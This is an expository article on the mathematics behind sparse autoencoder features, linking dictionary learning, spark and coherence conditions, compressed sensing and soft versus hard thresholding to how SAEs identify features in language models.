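# What sparse coding and compressed sensing imply about sparse autoencoder features

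## Sparse codes, dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal signals of a larger one. It rewrites each signal as a sum of a few patterns from a learned list of thousands or millions. Language model researchers treat these patterns as candidate concepts. In an early study, one pattern responded to words beginning with "w". Another, in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it shifted the model's output towards the bridge.

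*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, traces the mathematical problem behind SAEs to earlier work in two fields. Neuroscientists in the 1990s broke natural images into sparse sums of simple patterns and compared the patterns with cells in the visual cortex. Signal-processing researchers studied how to write a signal as a sum of a few entries from an overcomplete list, and worked out when only one such sum exists. Their results bear directly on the unsettled question of whether the features an SAE finds are the variables the model really has or one of several workable descriptions.

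### Activations and neurons

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. In the simplest networks, each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant vector and applies a fixed nonlinear function. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) calls each output coordinate of the linear step a neuron. Here, an activation is the vector of all d numbers that a network holds at one layer for one input. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), so it produces one activation per token at every layer.

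The easiest way to interpret an activation would be to assign each neuron a meaning. This works for some neurons, such as those in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves and little else. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) mention an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They also found a neuron in their own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

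Superposition, explained below, is the usual explanation for why training produces polysemantic neurons, but it is not the only one. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, A to D, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but must divide its probability among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has to choose between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, although nothing is in superposition. Polysemantic neurons are a reason to look for a better unit of analysis than the neuron, but they do not show what that unit is.

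### Linear representation and superposition

The most common proposal is that the unit is a direction. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature of the input has its own direction in the d-dimensional activation space, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the hypothesis its current form in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They stress that the features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and only the last step, from feature strengths to activation, is linear.

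The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis holds that all of a network's features are directions, and the weak version holds that some are. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list several counterexamples to the strong version, including language models that represent the days of the week on a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, because a failure for one feature in one model is little evidence about others. Whether a feature appears linear can also depend on how it is defined. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black stones from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but they distinguished the stones of the player about to move from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December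 2025, and a large share of the work they classify assumes the hypothesis to justify linear tools, including SAEs.

The hypothesis also combines two claims that Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Linear representation is the claim that the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility is the further claim that a single inner product with the activation recovers a feature's strength, up to a small error. Garg and colleagues show that linear representation does not imply linear accessibility, although Elhage and colleagues had treated accessibility as a benefit that comes with representation. Garg and colleagues also point out that SAEs rely on both, because an SAE reads features out with one linear map and writes them back with another.

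Superposition is linear representation with more features than dimensions. At most d directions in a d-dimensional space can be at right angles to one another, but the number that are *nearly* at right angles can grow exponentially with d. A network could in principle use these extra directions, but the features would then interfere with one another. When one feature is active, every feature with an overlapping direction appears slightly active too. If only a few features are active at a time, the interference stays small, and a nonlinear function can filter much of it out.

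Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained a tiny network to compress five synthetic features of unequal importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them.

- When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three.
- When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions.
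- At 90%, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

Elhage and colleagues created the toy model's features themselves, so they could call superposition its "ground truth" and not just a useful interpretation. They were much less sure what carries over to real networks. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and they add that SAE-like methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

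### Two ways to find a sparse code

Papers in this area use conflicting notation. For instance, Ivanitskiy and colleagues write x for the code, while most SAE papers write it for the activation. The formulas below use a single notation.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | activation: a vector of d numbers |
| D | dictionary: a d-by-m matrix whose columns, the atoms, are candidate feature directions of length 1 |
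| m | number of atoms, usually larger than d |
| z | sparse code: m coefficients, mostly zero, with x ≈ Dz |
| k | number of nonzero entries in z; the set of those entries is the support |

Sparse coding, the older method, looks for the dictionary and the codes that make the following quantity as small as possible, summed over all the activations in a dataset:

‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher sets. The penalty uses absolute values because k, though a more direct measure of sparsity, changes only in jumps. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent, the standard training method, would have no slope to follow. The atoms must have length 1. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues describe, training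 could shrink every coefficient and lengthen every atom to match, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser.

An SAE keeps this objective but computes z from x with a formula whose weights it learned in training, instead of searching for the best z for each x.

| | Sparse coding | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Code | the z that minimises ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, found separately for each x | z = σ(Wx + c), the same formula for every x |
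| Reconstruction | Dz | Dz + b |
| Training adjusts | D and all the codes | D, W, b and c |
| Work for a new activation | an iterative search | one pass |

Here W is an m-by-d matrix of encoder weights, b and c are constant vectors (biases), and σ is a function that sets small or negative entries to zero. Common choices for σ are ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK. TopK keeps only a fixed number of the largest entries, and this hard limit on k replaces the penalty. SAE researchers call the entries of z "latents".

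Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations of the 512 neurons in a single-layer language model. Most of their detailed analysis concerns an SAE with 4,096 latents, eight times the number of neurons. Later work trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations.

Both methods have to solve two problems, which O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) separate in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. Sparse inference means finding the code z for a given x when the dictionary D is fixed. Dictionary learning means finding D from many activations when the codes are also unknown. Sparse coding usually alternates between solving for the codes with D fixed and improving D with the codes fixed. An SAE trains its encoder and dictionary together.

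The dictionary and the encoder can fail independently. An SAE might have an excellent dictionary and still assign the wrong code to many activations, because its encoder applies the same matrix and simple function to all of them. O'Neill and colleagues use the term amortisation gap for the difference between the codes an encoder produces and the best codes that an unrestricted search could find. A researcher can repair this fault after training by keeping the dictionary D and replacing the encoder with a search. A wrong dictionary is a worse problem because no encoder can make up for it.

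Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose the weaker method, a sparse autoencoder, after trying several classical algorithms. They dropped those algorithms partly because of scale and partly because they worried that a thorough search might be "too strong" and recover features from the activations that the model itself cannot reach. A sparse autoencoder's encoder, like the model's own layers, reads activations with a matrix and a simple nonlinear function. The argument is reasonable, but choosing a method because it resembles the model's layers changes the aim from finding what the activations contain to finding what those layers could use, and the two may differ.

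### The three-vector example

A dictionary small enough to check by hand will serve as the running example. It has d = 2 and m = 3, and its atoms are three vectors of length 1 in the plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

D₁ = (1, 0), D₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), D₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

Ivanitskiy and colleagues use the same three vectors to store red, green and blue in two numbers. These vectors are as far apart as three unit vectors in the plane can be, but any two have an inner product of −0.5, so they interfere heavily.

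Suppose the true code is z = (3, 1, 0): the first feature has strength 3, the second has strength 1 and the third is absent. The activation is then

x = 3·(1, 0) + 1·(−0.5, 0.866) = (2.5, 0.866)

An SAE would receive only the two numbers on the right. Two equations cannot determine three unknowns, so any method that recovers (3, 1, 0) needs a further assumption, such as sparsity. The example is harder than a real network in one respect, because it has as many active features as dimensions, while in a language model k is normally far below d.

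### What "true variable" could mean

SAE papers often refer to "true" or "underlying" features, but they use these terms in at least three senses.

In the first, the true variables are the sparse factors that generated the activations. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) assume a list of latent variables behind the data, in which the 42nd entry might record whether an image contains an elephant. An unknown process turns these variables into images, and a network turns the images into activations. They argue that, under certain conditions, the two steps together amount to a linear map, which sparse coding can then undo. They concede that assuming such a process is somewhat controversial. The controversy is understandable because nobody has a list of the factors behind ordinary text, as researchers do for synthetic data they generate themselves.

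In the second sense, which needs no such list, the true variables are the features that every good training run finds. Researchers at Conjecture, an AI company, relied on this idea in an early experiment with SAEs. They reasoned that a learned dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so two dictionaries trained from different starting points should agree only if both are right. This sense is practical because researchers can measure agreement on any model. However, it is weaker than it looks, because two runs with the same objective might share the same error.

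In the third sense, a true variable is a quantity that the network's later layers use. A feature could meet the first two tests and fail this one. For example, a model's activations might reliably record a document's language even though nothing downstream depends on it. Barez and colleagues' definition requires a feature to be causally relevant to the expression of its concept, and they warn that a coherent human interpretation does not establish this. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They took no position, although similar features across different models suggested to them that features have some existence beyond any one model.

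### From a good SAE to the model's variables

The case for a particular SAE usually rests on two observations, that it reconstructs activations well and that people can say what its latents respond to. Neither is strong evidence on its own. In Conjecture's experiment on synthetic data with known features, an SAE with a suitable penalty recovered those features closely, but one with too weak a penalty recovered them poorly despite a low reconstruction error. Concluding from the two observations that these latents are the model's variables requires five premises.

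1. The activations are sparse linear mixtures. Each x equals Dz, up to a small error, for some fixed dictionary D and a code z with few nonzero entries.
2. The codes are unique. Given that dictionary, only one sparse code fits each activation.
3. The dictionary is unique, and training finds it. Only one dictionary fits the whole body of activations, apart from the order, sign and scale of its atoms, and the SAE's training arrives at that one.
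4. The encoder reads the codes correctly, in a single pass.
5. The network computes with these features.

The first four premises together would make the latents true variables in the first sense. The third by itself would explain agreement between training runs, and only the fifth concerns the third sense. The following sections test these premises, starting with whether the code is unique when the dictionary is known.

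## When an activation has only one sparse code

Suppose we know the correct dictionary D and only need to find the code z. Because m is larger than d, infinitely many codes satisfy x = Dz. Requiring the code to have at most k nonzero entries rules out most of them and, under the right conditions, leaves exactly one.

### The spark condition

The exact condition for a sparse code to be unique concerns linear dependence among the atoms. A set of atoms is linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them equals zero and the weights are not all zero. The spark of a dictionary is the number of atoms in its smallest linearly dependent set. The word dates from 2003. *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing* (2012) explains that it combines "sparse" and "rank".

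Each activation has at most one k-sparse code if and only if the dictionary's spark is greater than 2k, meaning that every set of 2k or fewer atoms is linearly independent.

- Suppose two different k-sparse codes z and z′ produce the same activation. Their difference h = z − z′ satisfies Dh = 0 and has at most 2k nonzero entries. The atoms at those entries are therefore linearly dependent, and the spark is at most 2k.
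- Suppose instead that some 2k or fewer atoms are linearly dependent, so that Dh = 0 for a nonzero h that uses only those atoms. Divide the nonzero entries of h into two groups of at most k. Put one group into a code u, and put the other, with its signs reversed, into a code v. Then h = u − v, so Du = Dv, and one activation has two different k-sparse codes.

Any d + 1 vectors in a d-dimensional space are linearly dependent, so the spark never exceeds d + 1, and uniqueness for all k-sparse codes requires k to be at most d/2. Atoms drawn at random from a continuous distribution have spark d + 1 with probability one. Other dictionaries can have a much lower spark even when they have full rank, which is easy to check. *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) gives an example with rank 4 and spark 3.

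*A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) notes that computing the spark is at least as hard as finding the sparsest solution of a linear system. The direct method is to test every combination of atoms, which for a dictionary of 73,728 atoms and k = 20 means more than 10¹⁴⁶ sets of 40 atoms.

### Three codes for one activation

In the three-vector example, D₁ + D₂ + D₃ = 0 and any two atoms are linearly independent, so the spark is 3. The theorem therefore guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1, which doesn't cover the true code (3, 1, 0) because it has two nonzero entries.

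Because the atoms sum to zero, subtracting the same number t from all three coefficients leaves the activation unchanged. Every code for x = (2.5, 0.866) therefore has the form (3 − t, 1 − t, −t), and one entry is zero when t is 0, 1 or 3.

| t | Code | L1 norm (sum of absolute values) | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1, 0) | 4 | none negative |
| 1 | (2, 0, −1) | 3 | mixed |
| 3 | (0, −2, −3) | 5 | none positive |

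All three codes have k = 2, so sparsity alone doesn't distinguish them. The L1 penalty favours the wrong one, (2, 0, −1), which has the smallest L1 norm of any code for this activation. A search that minimised the L1 norm over codes of either sign would reconstruct the activation perfectly, but it would understate the first feature, miss the second and give a negative value to the third, which is absent.

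Requiring non-negative coefficients removes the ambiguity. The coefficients are all non-negative only when t ≤ 0, and any t below zero makes all three positive, so (3, 1, 0) is the only non-negative code with two or fewer nonzero entries. It also has the smallest L1 norm among the non-negative codes.

The spark argument extends to non-negative codes. Two non-negative k-sparse codes for the same activation differ by a vector h with Dh = 0, at most k positive entries and at most k negative ones. Conversely, splitting any such h into its positive and negative parts gives two such codes. Non-negative k-sparse codes are therefore unique exactly when every nonzero h with Dh = 0 has more than k positive entries or more than k negative ones. In the example, every such h is a multiple of (1, 1, 1) and has three entries of the same sign, so uniqueness extends to k = 2.

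This matters because SAE codes are normally non-negative. The open SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models described in *Gemma Scope* (2024) enforce this through the encoder's nonlinear function. A TopK encoder could keep a negative value, but Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, found that trained ones almost never did. The classical theorems mostly allow both signs, so they can understate how much an SAE's code can identify. But non-negativity is an assumption about the network. If the true code had been (2, 0, −1), a non-negative search would have returned the wrong code, (3, 1, 0), and still reconstructed the activation perfectly.

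The restriction also affects the dictionary, because a quantity that can be positive or negative needs two atoms if coefficients cannot be negative. Trained SAEs do often contain pairs of nearly opposite atoms, as Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) point out in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. With signed codes, an exactly opposite pair makes the code non-unique even at k = 1, because +1 on one atom equals −1 on the other. Nelson and colleagues therefore let the coefficients take both signs, which makes such pairs unnecessary. In the three-vector example, however, allowing both signs would remove the only information that singled out (3, 1, 0).

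Requiring non-negative coefficients does not always make a code unique either. Nelson and colleagues construct a dictionary with four atoms in one plane, two at right angles and two between them. The vector halfway between the outer atoms can be written as a positive combination of either the outer pair or the inner pair. They use this dictionary to prove that two encoders can share a dictionary and produce the same reconstructions but activate different features. All the atoms in their construction lie in a k-dimensional subspace, which is unlikely in a trained SAE. The result shows only that a fixed dictionary and a low reconstruction error do not guarantee unique codes.

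### Coherence and the restricted isometry property

Since nobody can compute the spark of a large dictionary, the classical theory relies on conditions that imply a large spark. The easiest to check uses the coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. Every k-sparse code is unique if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

*Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) restates this result, which goes back to Donoho and others, and proves it as follows. The inner products of any 2k atoms form a 2k-by-2k matrix whose diagonal entries are 1 and whose other entries are at most μ in absolute value. By Gershgorin's theorem, every eigenvalue lies within (2k − 1)μ of 1. If (2k − 1)μ is less than 1, no eigenvalue is zero, so the atoms are linearly independent. Rearranging this inequality gives the bound.

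In the three-vector example, μ = 0.5 and the bound is k < 1.5, the same bound the spark gives. Computing μ for 73,728 atoms takes about 2.7 billion inner products, which is routine on modern hardware.

Coherence is convenient, but one close pair of atoms can ruin the bound for the whole dictionary. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) recommends the Babel function as a fuller measure. This function sums each atom's absolute inner products with the r other atoms that overlap it most, then takes the largest sum. By the same Gershgorin argument, codes are unique if this value is below 1 for r = 2k − 1. This condition is never stricter than the coherence bound and is often looser, but a pair of duplicate atoms still violates it.

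The restricted isometry property (RIP) is a condition on groups of atoms. A dictionary has the RIP of order s, with constant δ between 0 and 1, if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every s-sparse code z. In words, D changes the length of a sparse code only slightly. At order 2k, the left-hand inequality prevents the difference between two k-sparse codes from mapping to zero, so the codes are unique. It also guarantees that codes far apart produce activations far apart, which becomes important when there is noise. In the example, δ is 0.5 at order 2. At order 3 the code (1, 1, 1) maps to zero, and no δ below 1 will do.

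Certifying the RIP for a given matrix is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Nelson and colleagues instead measure an approximate version, limited to the combinations of atoms that an SAE activates. The full property is useful mainly because random dictionaries have it with high probability, so one can assume it in a theorem without checking.

### Basis pursuit and phase transitions

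Even when the sparse code is unique, we still need a way to find it, and searching directly for the sparsest code is also NP-hard. Basis pursuit solves an easier problem by finding the code with the smallest L1 norm among those that satisfy Dz = x exactly. Standard linear programming software can do this.

Whether basis pursuit succeeds depends on the same vectors h with Dh = 0. Moving from the true code z to another code z + h can lower the L1 norm on the support of z by at most the sum of |h| over those entries. It raises the norm on the remaining entries by the sum of |h| over them. If the rise is always larger than the greatest possible drop, z has the smallest L1 norm. In the three-vector example, h = (1, 1, 1) allows a drop of 2 on a two-entry support and a rise of 1 on the remaining entry. When both true coefficients have the same sign, the full drop occurs and basis pursuit fails.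 In this example, it would therefore fail on every non-negative code with two active features, unless it also required non-negative coefficients.

The coherence bound is enough to rule out such failures and ensure uniqueness. In 2006, Candès, Romberg and Tao and, separately, Donoho published a result that requires far fewer dimensions. As Garg and colleagues state it, there are dictionaries with d of the order of k log(m/k) for which basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse code exactly. Random Gaussian dictionaries have this property with high probability. Apart from the logarithm, the number of dimensions grows in proportion to k, whereas reading each feature with a single inner product requires a number that grows roughly as k².

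"Of the order of" leaves out a constant, and the constant decides whether a particular SAE qualifies. Experiments on random dictionaries can estimate it because the change from success to failure is abrupt. If a researcher holds m and d fixed and raises k, recovery succeeds almost every time up to a critical value and then fails almost every time. The larger the dictionary, the narrower the range in between. This is called a phase transition, by analogy with freezing. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, varied the number of dimensions in synthetic data across a grid of values of m and k, and consistently saw the transition near

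d = 2k ln(m/k)

This is a rule of thumb from their simulations, not a theorem, and it is meant for large dictionaries. The three-vector example satisfies it, since 2 × 2 × ln(3/2) is about 1.6, which is less than d = 2, but signed L1 minimisation still returns the wrong code.

### The bounds for a Gemma-sized SAE

Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, has activations with d = 2,304 dimensions. A dictionary with 32 times as many atoms as dimensions would have m = 73,728 atoms. Published SAEs for this model come close to that size. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports results for widths up to 65,536, with k values such as 80, 160 and 320.

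With more atoms than dimensions, some atoms must overlap. The Welch bound gives the smallest coherence that m unit vectors in d dimensions could have:

μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

The bound follows from averaging the squared inner products. The m-by-m table of inner products has rank at most d, so the squares of its m² entries add up to at least m²/d. Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal and dividing by m(m − 1), the number of remaining entries, gives the expression under the root. The average square of those entries is at least this large, so the largest square is too.

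For the Gemma-sized dictionary, the Welch bound is 0.0205. Even a dictionary that reached this bound would satisfy the coherence condition only up to k = 24. The table compares the two conditions at four sparsity levels.

| k | Coherence must be below (the minimum possible is 0.0205) | Dimensions needed by 2k ln(m/k) (2,304 available) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0256 | about 330 |
| 80 | 0.0063 | about 1,090 |
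| 160 | 0.0031 | about 1,960 |
| 320 | 0.0016 | about 3,480 |

At k = 80 and above, no dictionary of this shape can satisfy the coherence condition, however it is trained. The rule of thumb is much looser. It is met up to about k = 193, which includes k = 160 but not k = 320. The conclusions are the same at a width of 65,536. The coherence guarantee still stops at k = 24, and the rule requires about 1,925 dimensions at k = 160 and 3,406 at k = 320.

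A random dictionary shows how pessimistic the coherence bound is. Among 2.7 billion pairs of atoms, a few will overlap much more than average by chance, so the coherence is about 0.13 and the bound guarantees unique codes only up to k = 4. By the spark condition, the same dictionary has unique codes up to k = 1,152, and by the rule of thumb, basis pursuit should find them up to about k = 193.

### Worst cases, typical cases and learned dictionaries

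Much of this difference arises because the coherence bound is a worst-case guarantee, while phase-transition experiments measure the typical case. The bound covers every k-sparse code, including those with the least favorable combination of atoms and signs. In the experiments, the active atoms are chosen at random.

Worst-case and typical-case guarantees differ because interference usually cancels in part. In a random dictionary with d = 2,304, two atoms overlap by about 0.021 on average. If 160 active features of equal strength all interfered with one reading in the same direction, they would add about 3.3 to a true value of 1. With random signs, the overlaps mostly cancel and the total is about 0.26. A typical-case guarantee can therefore hold for a much higher k, but it allows failures on unusual codes.

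Real activations fit neither description well, because related features tend to be active together. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary by sparse coding on the image model CLIP. Six of its atoms respond to aspects of golden retrievers, such as fur, tails and muzzles. Pairs of these atoms have inner products of about 0.5, as large as the overlaps in the three-vector example. Of the images that activate at least one atom in a pair, 32 to 50% activate both. A random draw from thousands of atoms would almost never produce such a combination.

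Learned dictionaries also contain duplicate atoms, which random ones almost never have. Choi and colleagues found them in several kinds of SAE, particularly those with ReLU encoders. Their own sparse coding method also produced 9,270 duplicates in a CLIP dictionary of 12,288 atoms when it had no penalty on similar atoms and no step to re-estimate the coefficients. An exact duplicate lowers the spark to 2 and raises the coherence to 1, so every guarantee in this section fails, even with non-negative coefficients. The practical damage may be small, though, because the activation still determines the sum of the two atoms' coefficients, and only the split between them is arbitrary.

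The evidence on overlap in general is mixed. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that standard SAEs favour nearly orthogonal atoms, because their encoders select features in a single step and overlapping atoms would interfere. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned an SAE with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B at k = 20, found that overlap was highest when they did not penalise it, and concluded that features do not become orthogonal by themselves. Both findings can hold if most pairs of features overlap very little and a minority overlap a lot. Such a dictionary would have low average overlap but still fail for the groups of related features that an interpreter would most want to distinguish.

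One response is to build randomness into the learned dictionary. Mendoza-Smith allows each atom to be nonzero in only a few coordinates, chosen at random before training. If every set of 2k atoms covers enough different coordinates, and no atom puts too much of its weight on a single coordinate, k-sparse codes are provably unique. On the language model Qwen2.5-3B, an SAE with seven nonzero coordinates per atom kept 84% of an ordinary SAE's score for preserving the model's predictions and learned 293 times fewer dictionary values. But checking the coverage condition is also NP-hard, and Mendoza-Smith presents the theorem as motivation for the design, not as a guarantee that the SAEs in the experiments have unique codes.

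### Imperfect reconstruction

All the results so far assume that x equals Dz exactly. SAEs leave an error, and with an error there is no longer one correct code but a set of acceptable ones. The RIP limits how widely that set can spread. Suppose two k-sparse codes z and z′ both reconstruct x to within a distance ε. Their reconstructions are then at most 2ε apart, and the RIP of order 2k gives

‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε / √(1 − δ)

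As ε shrinks to zero, the sparse code becomes exactly unique again. Nelson and colleagues prove a related result for two separately trained SAEs. Given their approximate RIP and sufficiently varied data, the two SAEs' dictionaries and codes must converge as the reconstruction error goes to zero.

The bound weakens quickly as the dictionary approaches its limit. By the Gershgorin argument, (2k − 1)μ can replace δ. For the Gemma-sized dictionary at the Welch bound and k = 24, two acceptable codes could then differ by more than ten times the reconstruction error.

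Reconstruction errors in practice are large enough for this to matter. Nelson and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with k = 40 on the language model Pythia-160M, scaling each activation to length 1, and obtained a mean squared error of 0.166, so a typical reconstruction is off by about 0.41. Even in the best case, δ = 0, the bound allows two equally accurate codes to differ by 0.81. The bound therefore guarantees that a feature belongs to every acceptable code only if its coefficient exceeds 0.81, but a typical coefficient is about 0.15 when 40 nearly orthogonal atoms share an activation of length 1.

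## Soft and hard thresholding

An SAE's reconstruction is never exact, so a small coefficient may reflect a weak feature or just noise. Sparse coding algorithms and SAEs both therefore set coefficients below some threshold to zero. Individual methods differ in how they treat the coefficients above the threshold, and this difference led to several changes in SAE design during 2024.

### The two rules

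Let u be a coefficient before thresholding and θ the threshold. For non-negative codes, the rules are:

- Soft thresholding returns u − θ if u is above θ, and zero otherwise.
- Hard thresholding returns u itself if u is above θ, and zero otherwise.

With θ = 1, they give:

| Input | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Hard | 0 | 1.1 | 3 |

For signed codes, both rules compare the absolute value of u with θ and keep the sign.

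David Donoho and Iain Johnstone analysed both rules in the 1990s as ways to remove noise from signals, and their account of the trade-off is still standard. Soft thresholding is continuous, so a small change in the input never causes a large change in the output, but it underestimates every surviving coefficient by θ. Hard thresholding leaves those coefficients unchanged, but its output jumps at the threshold. With θ = 1, moving the input from 0.99 to 1.01 moves the output from 0 to 1.01, so a little noise can switch a feature near the threshold on or off.

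### Proximal operators

Each rule is the exact solution to a small optimisation problem. The proximal operator of a penalty r takes an input u and returns the v that minimises

½(v − u)² + r(v)

The first term keeps v close to u, and the second keeps the penalty low.

For the L1 penalty on a non-negative coefficient, r(v) = λv. Setting the derivative v − u + λ to zero gives v = u − λ, or v = 0 if u is less than λ. This is soft thresholding with θ = λ.

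The L0 penalty adds λ to the objective for any nonzero v, whatever its size. The best nonzero choice is therefore v = u, which gives an objective of λ, while v = 0 gives u²/2. Keeping u gives the lower value when u is greater than √(2λ), so the result is hard thresholding with θ = √(2λ). If a limit of k nonzero entries replaces the penalty, the best choice is to keep the k largest entries unchanged, as TopK does.

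Soft thresholding is biased because it uses the L1 norm as a substitute for counting nonzero coefficients, and L1 penalizes a coefficient's size as well as its presence.

### Iterative thresholding

A proximal operator treats each coefficient separately, but overlapping atoms make the coefficients depend on one another. The iterative soft thresholding algorithm (ISTA) handles this by alternately reducing the reconstruction error and thresholding the coefficients. It minimises ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the ½ is a convention that only changes the scale of λ.

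1. Start with z = 0.
2. Compute the residual x − Dz, the part of the activation that the code does not yet explain.
3. Take the inner product of the residual with each atom, multiply it by a step size η and add the result to that atom's coefficient.
4. Soft-threshold every coefficient at ηλ.
5. Return to step 2 until the code stops changing.

A safe step size is 1/L, where L is the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. Iterative hard thresholding is the same algorithm with a hard threshold in step 4, or with a rule that keeps the k largest coefficients.

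In the three-vector example, L is 1.5, so η is 2/3. If we keep the codes non-negative and set λ = 0.1 for soft thresholding and k = 2 for hard thresholding, they develop as follows.

| Iteration | Soft (ISTA) | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.60, 0, 0) | (1.67, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (2.13, 0.13, 0) | (2.22, 0.22, 0) |
| 3 | (2.36, 0.36, 0) | (2.48, 0.48, 0) |
| 10 | (2.77, 0.77, 0) | (2.97, 0.97, 0) |
| Limit | (2.8, 0.8, 0) | (3, 1, 0) |

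ISTA finds the right support but makes each active coefficient 0.2 too small, which is twice the penalty weight λ. The overlap between the atoms explains the doubling. Lowering both coefficients by s changes the reconstruction by s(D₁ + D₂), a vector of length s. This adds s²/2 to the error and subtracts 2λs from the penalty, so the best s is 2λ. Once the support is known, ordinary least squares on the two active atoms removes the shrinkage and returns (3, 1, 0).

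Hard thresholding needs no correction here, but it is less reliable in general. ISTA minimizes a convex objective, so it cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Iterative hard thresholding has no such guarantee and can converge to the wrong support.

### From ReLU to JumpReLU and TopK

An SAE encoder applies one of these rules once, to the entries of Wx + c.

| Activation function | Rule | What sets the threshold |
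|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | soft | a learned bias |
| Gated | hard | a learned gate, separate from the estimate of size |
| JumpReLU | hard | a learned threshold for each latent |
| TopK | hard | the k-th largest entry for each activation |
| BatchTopK | hard | the largest entries across a batch of activations |

ReLU is a soft thresholding rule because its bias both sets the threshold and shrinks the readings that pass it. An absent feature often has a small positive reading because its atom overlaps with the atoms of other features. To remove these false readings, a ReLU encoder has to lower the bias, which also lowers every true reading by the same amount.

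*Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) showed that the L1 penalty lowers an isolated feature's coefficient by a constant that does not depend on the feature's strength. Features weaker than this constant get a coefficient of zero. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example in which an SAE with one feature and an L1 penalty weight of 1 reconstructs a true value of 1 as ½, because v = ½ minimises (1 − v)² + v.

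In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) measured this shrinkage in trained SAEs. They fixed the dictionary and each activation's support, then solved again for the best non-negative coefficients, as least squares did in the three-vector example. The new coefficients were larger on average in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK SAEs. Refitting closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between the two types, so shrinkage was not the only problem with ReLU. Training under an L1 penalty may also leave an SAE with worse encoder and decoder directions, which rescaling the coefficients cannot fix.

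The Gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues uses one calculation to select the active latents and another to estimate their size, and it applies the L1 penalty only to the selection. On language models of up to 7 billion parameters, it typically needed half as many active latents as a ReLU SAE for a similar reconstruction. The two calculations share their weights apart from a scale and a bias for each latent, so the gated encoder is equivalent to a single linear map followed by JumpReLU.

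Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained JumpReLU SAEs directly with an L0 penalty. Thresholds are hard to train by gradient descent because a small change in a threshold has no effect on almost every activation, so the gradient is zero. But the average loss over many activations changes smoothly, because raising a threshold switches off the latents whose readings were just above it. They estimated this effect from the readings in a narrow window around each threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, the resulting SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than Gated SAEs at every level of sparsity, and at least as accurately as TopK SAEs.

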